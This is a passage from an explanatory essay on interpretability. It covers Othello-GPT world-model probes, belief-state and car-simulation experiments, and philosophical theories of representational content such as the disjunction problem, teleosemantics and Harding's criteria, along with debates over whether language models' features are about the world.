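Neither experiment settles what the dog-head neuron detects, because a network can contain a good detector of heads and still base its final answer on fur. Testing the neuron on images of a dog's head covered in elephant skin, and of fur with no head, could show which arrangement of pixels it needs. But a photo of a china dog can contain that arrangement too, so a researcher needs a separate record of what was in front of the camera to compare with the neuron's activation.

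### Othello-GPT

Games and simulations provide such a record. The best-known case is Othello, a two-player game on an 8 by 8 board. The players take turns placing black or white discs, and each new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's own.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as C5 or D6, because the four central squares are already full when the game starts. The model was never shown the board, given the rules, or even told that C4 is next to C5. After training, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because when the researchers left out of training every game that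 began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

The hidden variable is the state of each square, which is empty, black or white. To look for it, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts a square's state from Othello-GPT's activations. The probe was wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when the activations came from a network with random weights.

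A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so the researchers also adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if they had stayed the same. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The second result is especially strong evidence that the model uses the information, since it can't have learned its responses to those boards from examples of them.

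Only a probe with its own hidden layer worked well. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, had an error rate of at least 20% in every test, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes had done poorly because the discs were labelled black or white, whereas Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player or to the opponent.

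A little algebra shows why this matters. Let m be 1 if a disc is the current player's and −1 if it is the opponent's, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m · t

No weighted sum of m and t equals their product in all four cases. If the network stores m along a direction, a linear probe for m will succeed and a linear probe for c will fail, even though m and c describe the same disc. Linear probes were right up to 99.6% of the time with the new labels, compared with about 75% with the old labels.

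The intervention became simpler too. To change the owner of a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the corresponding direction to the activations in each layer, which gave 0.10 errors per position. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc gave 0.02. Without intervention, both figures would have been about 2.7.

The board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules are enough when few squares remain empty. The model still uses the board late in the game, since editing it then gave only 0.112 errors on average, so the model seems to have several ways of finding legal moves.

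*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. Yuan and Søgaard learned a linear map from one model's activations to another's and found that the board features matched closely, with up to 99% accuracy even without paired examples. They regard this as much stronger evidence than the earlier probes. It avoids the worry that a probe has picked up a chance correlation, but models trained on the same games could share features that have little to do with the board. The interventions on Othello-GPT are more convincing evidence of a link to the board. Yuan and Søgaard also tested their models on producing two moves at once. With the full set of random games, models that made illegal single moves less than 0.1% of the time were wrong in 2.8 to 6.2% of cases.

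### What counts as a world model

Researchers often say that Othello-GPT has a "world model", but they use the term loosely. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a definition that researchers can test. It separates the world from the data, as in the chain from scene to pixels:

```
world W  --α-->  input X  --f₁-->  activations Z  --f₂-->  output Y
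```

Here α is the process of observation, such as a camera, and f₁ and f₂ are the two halves of the network. Let φ be a function that describes some aspect of the world, such as the colour of a disc, and g a function that reads the activations. The activations contain a world model if, for every state w of the world,

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Reading the activations gives the same answer as looking at the world, though in practice close agreement is enough. Both functions have to be simple. For example, g might have to be linear, and φ might have to be something a person can describe. Without that restriction, g could compute the answer itself, as the flexible maps in causal tests can.

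The definition alone still admits trivial cases, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions:

- The world model is learned if no equally simple function could read the same thing directly from the input.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function could read it from the output. Otherwise the task itself more or less forces the network to represent it.
- It is causal if it predicts some aspect of the output, and changing it changes that aspect accordingly.
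- It is local if all this holds only for some states of the world.

Counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding the locations of cities in a language model's activations doesn't show that the model worked them out. Accurate output isn't enough to show that a system has an internal model either, because a program could play tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences without containing anything one would want to call a model of the game.

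Othello-GPT does well by these standards for the colours of the discs, but not for which squares are occupied. Whether a square is occupied depends only on whether someone has played there, which a weighted sum of the moves can express, so occupancy doesn't count as learned in this sense. Colour does count, because it depends on all the flips. The edits show that the representation causally affects the model's output.

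But Othello is an unusual world because the list of moves completely determines the board, just as a text determines how many characters it has. The observation α loses no information, so the board is also a property of the input, though a complicated one. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when the input leaves the state of the world uncertain.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

A different kind of experiment introduces that uncertainty on purpose. Imagine a machine with two hidden states, A and B. It prints a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise prints a 0. After each symbol it switches state with probability 0.1. Someone who sees only the symbols can never be sure of the state, but can calculate how likely each one is. If b is the probability of A before a 1 appears, Bayes' rule gives

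q = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

and allowing for a possible switch, the new probability is

b′ = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

If b starts at 0.5, a 1 raises it to 0.74 and a second 1 raises it to about 0.84. Each of these probabilities is called a belief state, meaning the best estimate anyone could make from the symbols so far. The term doesn't imply a mind. The machine may be in B even when b is 0.84.

If a machine has three hidden states, each belief state is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For some machines, the points that can occur form an intricate fractal. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next symbol from such a machine. Because they had designed the machine, they could calculate its belief states, and they looked for a linear map from the network's activations to those states. The map recovered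 the fractal from the trained network. The network had received only symbols, with no information about the number of states or how they were connected.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's conditions suggest a reason for caution. In the two-state example, the probability of a 1 is

p = 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.6b

so anyone who has the network's prediction p can recover b as (p − 0.2)/0.6. A network that predicts well must then contain the belief state in some form, and finding it is no great surprise. Shai and colleagues also used a machine for which this doesn't work, because different belief states can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only in what follows later. A linear map could still separate them, provided that it read several layers together. This is the more informative result, since the network kept information that its next prediction didn't require.

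In both cases, the evidence came from fitting a map to activations without intervening on them, so it is weaker than the Othello evidence on whether the network uses what the map finds. It is also unclear how far the result extends to larger worlds. Twenty hidden switches, each on or off, have 1,048,576 combinations, and a full belief state assigns a probability to every one. If the switches are independent, 20 probabilities are enough. A network with limited capacity might store only those 20, or only a best guess and some measure of its uncertainty. A researcher looking for the complete belief state would then not find it.

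### The position of a car

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, also uses images, but takes them from a world the researchers control, a simple simulation of a car in a valley between two hills. Goodfire trained a model to predict the next image from the car's current state and a random push to the left or right.

The variable is the car's position. The researchers plotted the activations of the model's image encoder for pictures of the car at different positions. The points lay along a curved line, with neighbouring positions next to each other. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to the points. When they moved the activations along this curve, the car moved smoothly up and down the hill in the predicted pictures.

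They compared this with the more common method of moving in a straight line from one set of activations to another. That line leaves the curve. For example, the point halfway between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are opposite points on a circle, is (0, 0), which isn't on the circle and corresponds to no position. In the experiment, the pictures along straight lines became garbled. Some lines crossed the curve again elsewhere, and the car jumped to the position for that part of the curve.

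The contrast between the two methods is strong evidence that the curve matters to the model's output. Goodfire reports the contrast in pictures, without error rates, so we can't compare its precision with that of the Othello edits.

The car's position is a weaker example of a world model than the colour of a disc, though. If the background never changes, the horizontal position is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, found by subtracting the background, multiplying what is left of each pixel by its column number, and adding the results. A linear function could therefore compute the position from the input, and also from the output, which is another picture of the car. The position probably counts as causal, but not as learned or emergent if "simple" means linear.

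The simulation also doesn't separate the car's position on the hill from its position in the picture, because the view is fixed. If the view moved sideways, the car would appear at different pixels while staying at the same point on the hill, and we could check which position the encoder's activations followed. This test would need a model trained on moving views, since otherwise a failure to follow the position on the hill might only mean that the pictures were unfamiliar.

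### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Probes and interventions look for one variable at a time. Even if a network represents many of them correctly, they might not fit together into a possible world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this with transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The models almost always proposed a legal next turn. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from a model's routes contained streets that don't exist, some running in impossible directions or passing over other streets.

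Their tests rely on a simple requirement. If two routes end at the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they end in different situations, there should be some continuation that it allows after one and not the other. Writing S(x) for the true state after a sequence x, and C(x) for the set of continuations that the model allows, this means

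C(x) = C(y) exactly when S(x) = S(y)

Testing only the next turn can miss large failures. If going straight is legal at 95% of intersections, a program that always answers "straight ahead" will give a legal move 95% of the time without keeping track of anything. The faults appear over longer stretches or in unusual situations. Some of the taxi models, for example, performed badly when the researchers forced them to make detours.

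Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to Othello. A model trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games did poorly. This agrees with the results from the original probes, which were wrong at least 9.4% of the time for championship games. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games cover much less of what can happen on the board. The claim that Othello-GPT has a world model therefore applies to particular weights and the games used to train them, not to transformers that learn Othello in general.

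These tests examine only behaviour, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave out of their definition. The two approaches can give different results. A network might have a readable representation of the board but also rely on shortcuts that sometimes contradict it, as Othello-GPT may do late in the game. Behavioural tests would reveal the contradiction but not its source, and a probe might show an accurate board throughout.

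### When nobody has the true state

In every one of these experiments, the researchers had a source for the correct answer other than the network itself. Li, Hopkins and colleagues needed the true board to train their probes and the rules of Othello to score their edits. Shai and colleagues calculated belief states from a machine they had built. Goodfire got the car's position from its own simulation, and Vafa and colleagues had a map of New York.

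The key also has to use the right terms. Researchers had the correct colour of every disc in 2022, but they didn't find the linear representation until a year later, when the same discs were labeled differently. For a network trained on ordinary text, a researcher would have to guess both what the hidden variables are and how the network divides them up. One idea is to run the belief-state experiment backwards, by looking for repeating patterns in the activations and inferring from them what kind of hidden process the network has adapted to. Someone would still have to match the pattern to something outside the network to identify the process as, for example, the weather or a writer's mood.

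Tests on photographs usually rely on labels in place of a record of what was actually photographed. But the person who labels a picture "dog" has generally seen only the picture. If the labeler and the network both mistake a china dog for a real one, their answers will agree, and the test will wrongly count the network as correct.

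## When would an activation be wrong about the world?

If a network and a human labeler both classify a china dog as a real dog, the network's activation is wrong only if it represents dogs, rather than dog-shaped things or whatever people label "dog". Philosophers call what a state represents its content, and the physical state that carries the content its vehicle. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. Experiments measure vehicles, such as a neuron's activation, which has a size but is neither true nor false. To say that an activation is mistaken, we need an account of what gives it its content.

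### A horse, or a cow at night

The standard difficulty for such accounts is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in the 1980s. Someone looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. Call the brain state that horses normally produce H. The problem is that a natural theory of content implies that no mistake occurred:

1. A state represents whatever reliably causes it.
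2. Horses reliably cause H.
3. Cows seen at night also reliably cause H.
4. So H represents "horse or cow at night".
5. A state is mistaken only if what it represents is absent.
6. When a cow at night causes H, a "horse or cow at night" is present, so H is not mistaken.

The same reasoning applies to anything else that regularly triggers H, so responding to a regular trigger could never be an error. But people do mistake cows for horses. The usual response is to deny that reliable causes are enough to determine content, and the rival theories differ in what they add.

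Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a related difficulty that Fodor also raised. A dog causes a brain state through reflected light and an image on the retina, and causation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents the dog, the light or the image. Similarly, an activation in a vision network could represent a property of the image or a property of the scene.

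*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (Wentworth and Petersen, 2025) applies the disjunction problem to neural networks. Its example is a network that removes noise from pictures. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the network activates its horse direction and cleans up the picture as if it showed a horse. The direction represents only horses, but it is sometimes wrong. A researcher who collects images that activate it will find horses and some cows, and may mistakenly conclude that the direction is polysemantic.

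We can't tell from the list of images which of these two explanations is right, but we might be able to tell from the rest of the network. If other neurons in the layer allow later layers to distinguish cats' faces from the fronts of cars, neuron 4e:55 has several uses and the network isn't making an error. In the imagined case, however, the network goes on to draw a horse.

What looks like an error in the network may instead be a fault in the measurement. One reader of the dialogue gave the example of an SAE feature for cats that also responds to raccoons. The network's own cat detector may make this mistake, or the SAE may have found a slightly wrong direction. Even if the detector is at fault, later layers may correct the error, so the network as a whole may still be right.

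### A curve that the labeler missed

The curve experiments include a real case of this kind. Neuron 3b:379 fired for some images in which Nick Cammarata had seen no curve, and his team later found faint curves in them. But they also attributed some of its activity to noisy images that make it misfire, and calling this a misfire assumes a standard that the neuron failed to meet.

Suppose three photographs activate the neuron strongly, and a person sees no curve in any of them:

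| What the photograph contains | If the content is "curved line in the image" | If the content is "curved edge of an object" |
|---|---|---|
| The rim of a cup, almost hidden in shadow | Correct | Correct |
| Camera noise that happens to form a faint arc | Correct | Mistaken |
| Fur, with no arc in the pixels | Mistaken | Mistaken |

If the content is "whatever activates this neuron", all three responses are correct. We can tell which row a photograph belongs in by inspecting its pixels carefully, but we need a theory of content to choose the column.

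### Information and causes

Choosing the content about which the state carries the most information makes the disjunction problem worse. Suppose that 40 of 100 scenes contain a horse, 10 contain a cow at night and 50 contain neither, and that H is active only in the 50 scenes with a horse or a cow. H then carries 1 bit of information about whether a scene contains "a horse or a cow at night", but only 0.61 bits about whether it contains a horse. A researcher using this rule would choose the first label, so H's responses to cows would not count as errors.

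Requiring causation doesn't help, because the cows also cause H. We could count only causes that operate under good viewing conditions, such as daylight, but we would then need to define good conditions without relying on whether H is accurate in them.

Baker and colleagues describe two ways to introduce a standard. Their example is a region of the human brain that responds to faces. Suppose it responds exactly the same way to some electrical outlets that look like faces. Judged only by the information it carries, the region represents "faces or face-like objects". But if its task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake.

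The other way relies on the format of the information. The full pattern of brain activity might distinguish faces from outlets, but a later stage that can only take a weighted sum of that activity might still classify some outlets as faces. This explains how an error arises, but it assumes that the later stage is supposed to separate faces from outlets, so the standard for error still comes from the task.

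### What selection favoured

Teleosemantics tries to derive the standard from history, using biological function as its model. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals with hearts survived and reproduced, so only the pumping is its function. A heart that stops still has that function but fails to perform it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan and others argue that a state can likewise have the function of indicating horses, so responding to a cow would be a kind of malfunction. Fred Dretske, who had earlier tried to explain content through information, also came to rely on functions.

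The usual example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, flying things. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) explains that this habit persisted because those things were usually flies, or at least nutritious, not because they were small and dark. The frog therefore fails when it catches a dark pellet, even though the pellet has the same effect on its eyes as a fly.

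Philosophers disagree about whether the frog's visual state is also mistaken. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes theories that emphasize the system that uses a representation, such as Millikan's, from theories that emphasize the system that produces it, such as Karen Neander's. If the frog's eyes and nerves are working normally, the state usually doesn't count as a misrepresentation under a producer-based theory, because the problem lies in the environment. The same question arises when an arc printed on a T-shirt activates a curve neuron that is working exactly as training shaped it.

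For a network, training takes the place of evolution. Wentworth and Petersen conclude that researchers would have to study both what an activation does now and what training optimized it to do. Wentworth doesn't necessarily endorse teleosemantics, but he thinks it shows that the problem can be tackled.

The arithmetic of training gives this idea a definite meaning. Let w be a weight leading into a neuron with activation a, and let L be the network's error on one photograph. Ignoring refinements, a training step changes the weight by

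Δw = −η · ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂w

where η is the step size. The term ∂L/∂a measures whether a higher activation would have made the network's answer worse or better. The formula doesn't mention curves. If 3b:379's response to fur helped the network to name breeds of dog, training reinforced that response, and it is part of what the neuron was selected to do. If the response mostly increased the error, training worked against it, and what remains is a malfunction. Researchers could find out by repeating the training and recording these terms. The seven arguments for curve detectors concern only the finished network, so they can't answer this.

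One objection from readers of the dialogue is that training may never have selected against responding to cows at night. If no training photograph shows a cow at night, a detector for horses and a detector for "horses or cows at night" have the same training error. A defender can reply that horses were present in all the past successes, as flies were for the frog. That reply excludes the cow, but an "animal with a horse-like outline" was also present every time, so what the detector represents is still somewhat ambiguous.

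The reader who raised this objection suggested using future selection instead. On this view, if a friend points out the cow's horns and the viewer stops making the mistake, the earlier response was an error. But then whether today's activation is accurate would depend on whether someone retrains the network tomorrow, and a network that nobody retrains could never be wrong.

Another objection is that training optimizes the network as a whole. Its parts could each detect something as odd as "horse, submarine or tarantula's leg", as long as together they give the right answer. The formula is a partial answer to this, since it gives every weight its own correction. But each correction depends on the final error, so a neuron won't necessarily have a function that people can name.

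### Swampman and learned functions

Donald Davidson's Swampman is the best-known objection to relying on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a person. The copy behaves just as the person would, but has no evolutionary history, so classical teleosemantics implies that its internal states represent nothing.

The equivalent for networks is a random number generator that happens to print InceptionV1's weights. If content depends on history, this network's neurons would have none, even though every experiment on the curve detectors would give the same result. Researchers therefore couldn't read content from the weights and activations alone. Olah's hand-built curve circuit is a milder case. It wasn't trained either, but he designed it to detect curves, and design is a plausible source of functions.

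Landau and Keren favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's reply. Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but argues that it acquires some as it learns from its successes and failures. On his account, a function can come from natural selection, from learning through feedback, or from behaviour that helps the system persist. A state's content is the information that explains how the system succeeds at the tasks these processes have stabilized.

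Shea's account fairly clearly favours "curved line in the image" as the content of the curve neuron's activation. InceptionV1's task was to produce the category that people had assigned to each photograph. ImageNet's categories include comic books and book jackets as well as cups and wheels, so detecting printed curves could help with this task, just as detecting the rims of objects could. If that is the content, responding to a faint arc made of camera noise would be correct, and responding to fur would be an error unless it helped with the task.

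The same account makes the network's "dog" output harder to interpret, because training rewarded the network for matching labels. If people consistently label photographs of china dogs "dog", a network that also outputs "dog" has succeeded at the task it learned, even though the photographs show no real dog.

### Matching structures

Some philosophers base content on structure. A set of internal states corresponds structurally to a set of things in the world if there is a map f between them that preserves relations:

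R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds

Here R is a relation between internal states, such as being close together, and S is a relation between things in the world. Cells in a rat's hippocampus are the usual example. Each is active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the cells form a kind of map.

Correspondences in structure are too easy to find. The loop of activations in layer 3b shares its circular structure with the orientations of a curve, but also with compass directions and the hours on a clock. Williams gives a more extreme example, in which distances between patterns in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy.

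He therefore also requires that later processing respond to the internal relation, and that the system's success depend on how well that relation matches the one in the world. The frog's success doesn't depend on asteroids. With these conditions, structure usefully explains partial error, because an internal map can be more or less distorted. But we can only decide which external structure matters by asking what the system succeeds at, so this theory also needs an account of tasks.

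### Bad predictions and narrow labels

Another reply to Wentworth and Petersen doesn't rely on history. A commenter proposed that a horse state is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. If the viewer expects either brown fur or black and white patches, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe the state. If the viewer confidently expects a horse, the flashlight shows that they were wrong.

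If a network outputs probabilities, we can measure how wrong an activation is. Suppose that 80 of every 100 animals that activate a direction are horses and the rest are cows. A network that then predicts a horse with probability 0.8 has an average logarithmic penalty of 0.50, the lowest possible for a fixed prediction. A network that predicts a horse with probability 0.99 has a penalty of 0.93, because it treats the activation as a sign of a horse rather than of "probably a horse" and is wrong about the cows.

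This works best for networks that predict later observations, such as Goodfire's model of a car in a valley. It is harder to apply to InceptionV1, which outputs only scores for 1,000 numbered categories. We have to say what each number stands for before we can compare the scores with the world. A language model predicts text, so its predictions can be perfect even when the text it predicts makes false claims. Wentworth wrote that this kind of view, in which beliefs are about future observations, is close to his own, and that he and Petersen argue about it.

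Other readers thought the label was wrong. If the direction responds to horses and to cows that look like horses, perhaps it means "looks like a horse". Such a correction is sometimes right, and it resembles what happened when the curve researchers looked again and found faint curves. But a label can't be tested if it expands to cover every exception. "Looks like a horse to this network", for example, is true of every image that activates the direction. A researcher could find that a narrower label, such as "looks like a horse to people in poor light", is false by showing the images to people who haven't seen the activations.

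One commenter argued that interpretability only needs to establish what a network does. A complete list of the inputs that trigger an activation would be enough to predict behaviour on familiar kinds of input, but it would be less useful for explaining failures or deciding whether to correct a response.

### Harding's three criteria

Jacqueline Harding's 2023 paper turns ideas shared by many of these theories into experiments. For activations h to represent a property Z, she suggests three criteria:

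- Information: h carries information about Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for h to be wrong about Z.

She tests for information with probes. If H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, the information they carry satisfies

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − (the probe's average loss)

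For example, if a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about which one it is.

To test whether a model uses the information about Z in h, a researcher changes h so that probes for Z become less certain while probes for other properties give nearly the same readings. If the model uses that information, its output should get worse in a way that relates to Z. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children", and the researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular. If the probabilities of "is" and "are" change from 99% and 1% to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model only switches from "is" to "was", that is not evidence of use, because both verbs are singular.

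A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting the suspected error in an activation and checking whether the model's output improves. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it encoded "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher adjusts the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, without changing the other properties. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

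Ordinary activation patching is a slightly different test. A researcher who copies an activation from another sentence assumes that the model represented the property correctly there, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

Some of the cases already described come close to meeting all three criteria:

| Case | Information | Use | A test of misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve neuron 3b:379 | Drawn curves, hand labels | Suggested by the weights, without an intervention | Silence the neuron where it fires without a curve |
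| Disc colours in Othello-GPT | Probes | Editing a disc changes the predicted moves | Correct a misread disc and see whether an illegal move disappears |
| Character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Exact counts | Changing the count changes the line breaks | Restore the true count after "@@" has disturbed it |

The character count is the most promising case because its true value is always known. If inserting "@@" makes the model miss a line break, and restoring the correct count brings the line break back, then the model's count was wrong and that error explains the failure.

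To test the curve neuron, 3b:379, a researcher could collect photographs that InceptionV1 misclassifies and in which the neuron fires although people see no curve. If silencing the neuron tends to raise the probability of the right category, its activity was probably an error. If silencing it makes the answers worse, the neuron was contributing something useful, perhaps by detecting a faint curve or serving a second function. Erasing the suspected curve from the image would help to distinguish these two possibilities. One neuron may have little effect on the final answer, so measuring its effect on the next layer could be better, as Harding suggests for early layers in general.

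The criteria don't determine which property to test. Harding specifies the task and the true labels in advance, and accepts that if two properties can't be separated, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. Her tests can therefore show that an activation is wrong about curves in the image, assuming it represents curves, but they can't establish that it represents curves rather than the edges of objects.

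Geiger and colleagues apply the criteria to their network for comparing pairs. In one case where the network answers wrongly, the part that represents whether two inputs are the same has the value "same" for inputs that differ, and they argue that this misrepresentation helps explain the mistake. Others doubt that the third criterion is needed. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for beliefs, which it already requires to be accurate. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, and also objects that tying representation to one task makes the results less general. Leaving misrepresentation out of the definition is reasonable, but a researcher who wants to explain a particular failure still needs Harding's test or something like it.

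### Are a language model's features about the world?

Harding deliberately avoids the question of whether a system trained on text can represent anything beyond text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) traces this question to an older puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols, never to the things they stand for.

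Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can escape this problem. They take two conditions from teleosemantics: an internal state must carry information about something in the world, and training must have selected the state because it carried that information. In a later summary of their argument, they say that text provides this information indirectly, much as people learn about quarks and ancient cities from books. Williams sees a difficulty because people often use words for things that are absent or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

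The dispute is mainly about what training selects for. Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then usually fine-tune them, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when fine-tuning favours accurate answers, success depends on how the world is, so states that help to produce true answers acquire the function of tracking the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, also starts from teleosemantics but argues that features represent which words tend to appear together after the first stage of training, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward what people believe.

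An example from Williams helps to separate these positions. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard the news, and a model still answers "Warsaw":

| What training selected for | The answer "Warsaw" is |
|---|---|
| Likely next words | Correct |
| Agreement with what raters believe | Correct |
| True answers | Wrong |

The ICML paper has the stronger argument where reward depends only on raters' opinions. A frog that catches a pellet gets no food, even if the pellet looks like prey, but a false answer that a rater believes gets the same reward as a true one. Rewarding answers that raters believe usually improves accuracy, because raters' beliefs depend on the world, but training still selects answers for being believed. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly argues that language models' connection to the world derives from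 human raters. He adds that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals, which were selected for feeding and fleeing long before language existed. This argument is weaker when a program checks the answer, for example by running the model's code, because the reward then depends on whether the code works.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also treats having functions as a harder condition to meet than having links to the world, since humans too have only indirect links to many things they talk about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) is more optimistic and argues that language models' activations have truth conditions according to the leading theories of representation. Its argument relies partly on probes and on research into world models, so its strength depends on the evidence that the models use what the probes find.

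Predicting text may sometimes be enough without fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that a model trained on the moves of a board game may come to track the board because this improves its predictions. Othello-GPT fits this well, although the list of moves it receives completely determines the board. A model predicting ordinary text could use facts about the world as an intermediate step, or go directly from some words to others.

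Williams proposes an experiment to tell these apart. In some countries, the capital isn't the city that people mention most often with the country. For example, people mention Sydney more than Canberra with Australia, and Lagos more than Abuja with Nigeria. A researcher could adjust a model's activations to match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the most common pairs in text, then see which change improves performance more. For a model that has only learned to predict text, performance should mean giving high probability to likely words, even when they make a statement false.

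An experiment by Yida Chen and colleagues comes fairly close. When they moved two models' activations for a city away from the values that matched its real coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activations closer to those values helped only slightly. Williams points out that the researchers scored the answers for truth, although the models had learned only to predict text, and that they didn't test word statistics as an alternative explanation. The result shows that the models used something related to location, but not whether that was geography or the way people write about places.

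Adding a camera wouldn't automatically solve the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a model that receives pixels still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. This also applies to InceptionV1. Robots that learn from whether their actions succeed have a more direct connection to the world, because a robot that reaches for a cup and misses has failed regardless of what anyone believes.

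Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that networks have contents that match no human concept. In that case, a response that looks like an error about horses might be a correct response to something nobody has named.

### Does agreement between models settle content?

If very different networks develop the same representations, this might be because they are learning about the same world. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

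The evidence comes from comparing similarities. For a model f, researchers make a table of how similar its activations are for each pair of inputs:

K_f(i, j) = similarity of f(x_i) and f(x_j)

Two models are aligned if their tables match. If both place a horse, whether photographed or described, closer to a cow than to a car, their tables agree on that comparison, although their individual neurons may have nothing in common. Huh and colleagues found that alignment increased as models improved.

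*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) argues that part of this increase is an artefact of size. In an extreme case, two unrelated networks give random activations with far more dimensions than there are test inputs. The activations for almost any two inputs are then nearly perpendicular in both networks. Both tables therefore have large values where an input is compared with itself and values near zero elsewhere, so they look alike even though the networks have nothing in common.

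Much of the reported convergence disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction largely removes the growth with model size in centered kernel alignment, a common measure that compares whole tables. Growth remains in neighbour overlap, which compares only the inputs nearest to each one. If four of a horse picture's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in another, the overlap for that picture is 0.4. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are close to one another. Shi and colleagues argue that neighbour overlap cannot establish the Platonic hypothesis, which is about much stronger agreement.

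Landau and Keren argue that even perfect alignment would leave the disjunction problem unsolved. If two networks both place cows at night among the horses, their tables match whether both are detecting "horse or cow at night" or both are mistaking the cows for horses. They recommend studying what a model's later parts do with a representation, and work on circuits provides this kind of evidence.

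Agreement between models is more informative when their sources of error differ. Two vision models trained on photographs can share a mistake caused by the way cameras blur backgrounds. A text model isn't trained on photographs, so if it agrees with them, blur is less likely to explain the agreement. But people wrote the text and labeled many of the photographs, so a common false belief could still produce agreement among all three.

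## What do critics say interpretability still lacks?

Agreement between models doesn't establish what the activations are supposed to match, and neither does agreement with human labels. An interpretation connects a structure in the network with something outside it, such as a car. John Wentworth, who objected to researchers choosing their own units, calls this a two-sided problem in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, because researchers need an accurate description of the car as well as of the activations.

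Wentworth complains that exact descriptions of what activations represent exist only for toy problems. One is modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock with p hours. Small networks trained on it represent a number x with waves such as cos(2πkx/p), where k is a whole number. Researchers can calculate this wave for every x and compare it with the activations. There is no such formula for a car or a deceptive answer, so researchers use labels from people or other models.

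Wentworth calls a sufficiently exact definition a "True Name", and his favourite example comes from information theory. Suppose engineers want to know whether a device leaks its internal signal s through its radio emissions r. Zero correlation between r and s would not rule out a leak. If s is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and r = s², the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper can still tell from r whether s is 0. The mutual information between r and s is 0.92 bits in this case. If it were zero, an eavesdropper could learn nothing about s from r by any method.

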